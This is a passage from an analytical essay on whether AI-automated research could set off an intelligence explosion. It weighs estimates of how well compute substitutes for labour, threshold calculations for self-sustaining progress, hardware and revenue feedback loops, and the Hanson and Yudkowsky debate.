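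Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, buyers use $\sigma$ percent more compute per worker. Labour and compute are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Let $L$ be the amount of research labour and $K$ the compute for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight, the standard formula for the speed of progress is

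$$S=\left(\tfrac12 K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

If compute and labour are complements, with $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula becomes $2/(1/K+1/L)$. With 100 times the labour and the same compute, the speed is then 2/1.01, or about 1.98. If they are substitutes, with $\sigma = 2$, the formula becomes $((\sqrt{K}+\sqrt{L})/2)^2$, and the same increase in labour gives a speed of $(11/2)^2$, or about 30.

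| Research labour multiplied by | Speed with $\sigma = 0.5$ | Speed with $\sigma = 1$ | Speed with $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 | 2.0 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, the speed cannot exceed $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, however much labour is added. Sceptics at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If $\sigma$ were the same for AI research, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would make software progress only five or six times faster, and it would then slow down as ideas got harder to find.

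Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. The manufacturing estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. Over long periods $\sigma$ seems closer to 1, perhaps because people gradually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI systems might find such ways within weeks.

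Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the computing power each one needs. If a training method becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic could say that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and that the number of those stays fixed. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which reduced the number of such experiments the world could run.

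This is a good argument against the view that progress simply follows the number of large experiments. It is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the past efficiency gain came from a few methods that help mainly in large training runs. Efficiency would then have risen because the runs grew, whether or not researchers were short of experiments.

Davidson's best guess is that $\sigma$ lies between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times today's speed or higher. He bases this mainly on his sense that a ceiling below 10 times today's speed is implausible. He formed that view partly by talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, which none of them has ever had. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute for training could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

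Even without a ceiling, acceleration is not guaranteed. With $\sigma = 1$ and equal weights, having 100 times as many researchers makes research only ten times as fast. If $r$ describes research effort as a whole, it therefore has to be above 2 for AI labour alone to sustain the acceleration.

### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ for AI research itself. They collected yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. The figures cover staff numbers, pay, the rental price of chips and the compute each company used. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the estimate depends on how strongly companies responded by using more of it per person.

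In the baseline model, the estimated $\sigma$ is 2.58, which means that compute and labour are very good substitutes. In the second model, Whitfill and Wu assume that experiments have to grow along with the largest models. They therefore count how many training runs of the largest size a company's research compute could support, which they call frontier experiments. The estimated $\sigma$ is then −0.10. In theory $\sigma$ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

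The same history can support both results. In a made-up example, a company's staff grows tenfold over several years, the price of compute relative to pay falls to a tenth of its earlier level, and the company's training compute and research compute each grow 1,000-fold.

| | Counting compute | Counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to a researcher's pay | Falls to a tenth | Rises 100-fold |
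| Amount per researcher | Rises 100-fold | Falls to a tenth |
| Implied $\sigma$ | 2 | 0.5 |

The two columns describe the same company and differ only in what counts as one unit of experiment. In the first, the company has responded to a tenfold fall in price with a 100-fold rise in use, so it seems very willing to replace people with compute. In the second, each experiment needs 1,000 times as much compute and costs 100 times as much relative to pay, yet the company still runs the same number of experiments, so it seems barely able to do without them.

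The choice matters because, if $\sigma$ is below 1, a software-only explosion is possible only if algorithms would improve ever faster even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two models, and neither estimate is reliable. If the baseline were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but it did. The baseline estimate also depends on how the price of compute is measured. One alternative method lowers $\sigma$ from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this qualitatively similar, although a $\sigma$ below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes.

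The frontier model has a worse problem because companies rarely disclose their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. That ratio is nine to one, while Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three, though the two sources may define research compute differently.

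Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and labour and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips.

### What one more unit of capability is worth

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know $\sigma$ by looking at the loop as a whole. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this scale Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit more than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. They then ask how much more productive AI researchers have to become with each extra unit for progress to accelerate on fixed outside inputs. The condition has three factors:

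$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{return to research}}\times\ \varepsilon\ \times\underbrace{6.5}_{\text{index units per unit of efficiency}}>1$$

The return to research is 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 is the number of units the index rises when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). Better algorithms are assumed to have the same effect as more compute. The unknown $\varepsilon$ is the gain in research productivity per index unit, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Gaining one unit takes about that much more efficiency, so the new model must make research at least 15 percent more productive to support the next one-unit gain.

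For the actual value they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. The two are 16 units apart. At the start of this period, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster at all. By 2026, Anthropic staff in a company survey reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Sixteen equal steps that multiply to 4 are

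$$4^{1/16}\approx1.09$$

or 9 percent each, which is below the threshold.

This estimate is rough. People tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think a factor of four is very likely too high. The survey appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain and the 16 units don't describe quite the same thing. Labour is also only part of research. If it accounted for a third of the effort and $\sigma$ were 1, quadrupling workers' productivity would speed up research by a factor of only 1.6, or 3 percent per unit.

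The estimate could be too low, because an average over 16 units hides any recent rise. If AI had made no difference over the first eight units and the whole difference over the last eight, the recent figure would be 19 percent. The threshold could also be lower. Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress was 10 times a year instead of 3. That roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so the 9 percent would already be enough. But research effort has probably sped up too, which raises the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

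The calculation is therefore a reason to think that AI had not crossed the threshold by mid-2026, but one reasonable change in an assumption reverses that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues themselves stress that the gain per unit is probably increasing. In one comparison at Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 Claude models.

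There is also evidence of a bottleneck. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how much agents could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. If this is typical, many more copies of the same AI would soon run out of improvements to find, and further progress would require better models.

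Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI's gains are below the threshold and probably approaching it. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't a second measurement. Their evidence on automation is more useful. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Even if AI did that 26 percent instantly, the work overall would go only about 35 percent faster, assuming people did the rest at their old speed.

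### Why automating more tasks is not enough

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that the single number $r$ combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. He shows that acceleration on fixed chips needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, which leaves less AI labor for each.

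He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every four to seven months. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that remains for humans. He excludes the part of the horizon's growth that comes from more compute.

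Each kind of progress has its own return, which, like $r$, has a threshold of 1. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew random values for all the uncertain inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published estimates.

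The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it describes how far AI labour can replace human labour, but not whether either would have enough chips to test its ideas. His estimate of efficiency growth, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, has the same weakness as Eth and Davidson's figures, because part of it comes from methods that work best in large training runs. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale amount to only 0.09 a year. Dividing that by Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research effort, 0.86, gives a return of about 0.1. That is probably too low, because it is based on training efficiency, whereas the AI workforce depends on the cost of running models. But it shows how much of the case for acceleration depends on gains made while compute was growing.

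Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks to humans, so it doesn't cover full automation, which is where Eth and Davidson start. If AI became better than the best human researchers at choosing what to study, the model would count this only as a gain in efficiency. Such superhuman judgement is prominent in the 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, so the 49 percent figure is weak evidence about an explosion of that kind.

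### Adding chip design and chip factories

Even if improving software alone is not enough to accelerate AI progress, progress might accelerate once AI also improves its hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops, each including more of what AI development depends on. In the first, AI improves its software. In the second, it also takes over the research of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML and designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots also build the factories and make the chips, starting with the raw materials.

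| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 50% | $10^{12}$ |
| Chip technology | Many months, to change a production line and print chips | 65% | 75% | $10^{6}$ |
| Chip production | Years, to build a factory | 80% | 90% | $10^{5}$ |

The last column gives the factor by which each loop could raise effective compute before it reached physical limits (for chip production, using only energy captured on Earth). The percentages are rough judgements that assume full automation and ignore regulation and conflict, but there are reasons for their order. For chips, doubling the total research effort has historically produced about five doublings of computation per dollar. That effort includes spending on equipment as well as labour, so AI labour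 alone would achieve less. For production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which puts the loop exactly at the threshold. Any improvement in the robots pushes it above the threshold, unless raw materials become harder to get.

The wider loops are therefore more likely to accelerate, but slower to start. If robots could double the world's chip factories every three years, output would grow by 26 percent a year. By comparison, the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The AI industry can grow that fast partly because it buys capacity that would otherwise serve phones and other products. A fully self-sufficient industry would have no such capacity to buy, so closing the loop could at first slow growth.

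AI already does some of the design work. Chan and colleagues point to AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges the blocks of a circuit on a chip. Google has used its layouts in several generations of its AI chips. Another Google system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit in one of those chips. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve also discovered algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent.

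These systems let AI directly influence the hardware it runs on, whereas a better telescope can't improve a camera chip. But placing blocks and simplifying circuits are small parts of the work. Forethought expects chip research to be harder to automate than software, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies that don't train AI models. Testing a new manufacturing step also takes physical experiments, while a program can check code in seconds. Better designs still have to wait for a new factory and the power to run it, and much of that wait is for permits and construction, which better chip design can't speed up.

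### Revenue as part of the loop

AI companies don't have to make their own chips, because they can buy more with the revenue from better models. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include this economic loop. Revenue can pay for larger training runs and more data, or for more research compute, and both effects count towards the threshold of 1 along with the software loop.

Suppose the software loop contributes 0.6 (9 percent divided by the 15 percent threshold), and 10 percent more effective compute for training raises a company's revenue by 3 percent, an elasticity of 0.3. If training compute grows in proportion to revenue, the first route adds 0.3. If two-thirds of research effort is compute and the return to research is again 1, the second route adds two-thirds of 0.3, or 0.2. The total is 1.1, so the loops together pass the threshold of 1, although none does alone.

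The 0.3 is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the true value. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, but that investors still fund most of their spending. Investors can pay for chips long before customers do, but they can also stop for reasons unrelated to how good the models are.

The extended condition also assumes that a company can buy more chips without driving up their price. This is reasonable for one small firm, but the AI industry now buys most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. When memory is scarce, twice the revenue may buy much less than twice the chips, and the rest of the money goes to the memory makers, who can use it to build factories. The loop then still works, but only as fast as factories can be built. Cunningham and colleagues mention two further limits. AI investment might eventually outgrow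 what the economy can pay for, and local opposition has led companies to cancel $85 billion of American data-centre projects in three years.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where improvement comes from

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this boundary in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. Hanson thought the whole trading economy was the system that had improved itself for centuries, as people and firms specialised, bought what others made better and copied one another's ideas. In his view, people who imagined one machine improving itself were looking at the wrong system. He argued that most innovations are small and come from outside any one project, so a project that relied only on its own inventions would give up nearly all of them. He expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, but he did not expect one self-reliant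 system to leave the rest behind.

Yudkowsky replied that the designers stayed the same in all of Hanson's examples. Engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, but their brains worked no better than those of earlier engineers. An AI that improves its own design also improves the designer, and no economy has ever had such a loop. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to science and cities without any trade with other apes. According to Forethought's summary, he later thought that an intelligence explosion could last years or only seconds.

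So far, Hanson has been right about outside inputs. The companies with the most capable AI depend on a few chip and memory suppliers and on power grids they don't control, and they spend more on these every year. The comparison with apes doesn't support Yudkowsky much here, because early humans had hundreds of thousands of years to build everything their better brains could use. An AI on a fixed stock of chips would have to get all its gains from software.

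But Yudkowsky identified a difference between AI and scientific instruments, which have never designed their own successors. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026. To the extent that this continues, Hanson's argument from past economies is weaker, because the workers in those economies did not improve along with their tools. His argument would fail if AI researchers kept getting faster on a fixed stock of chips. Nobody has yet observed this, because every leading developer has kept adding chips.
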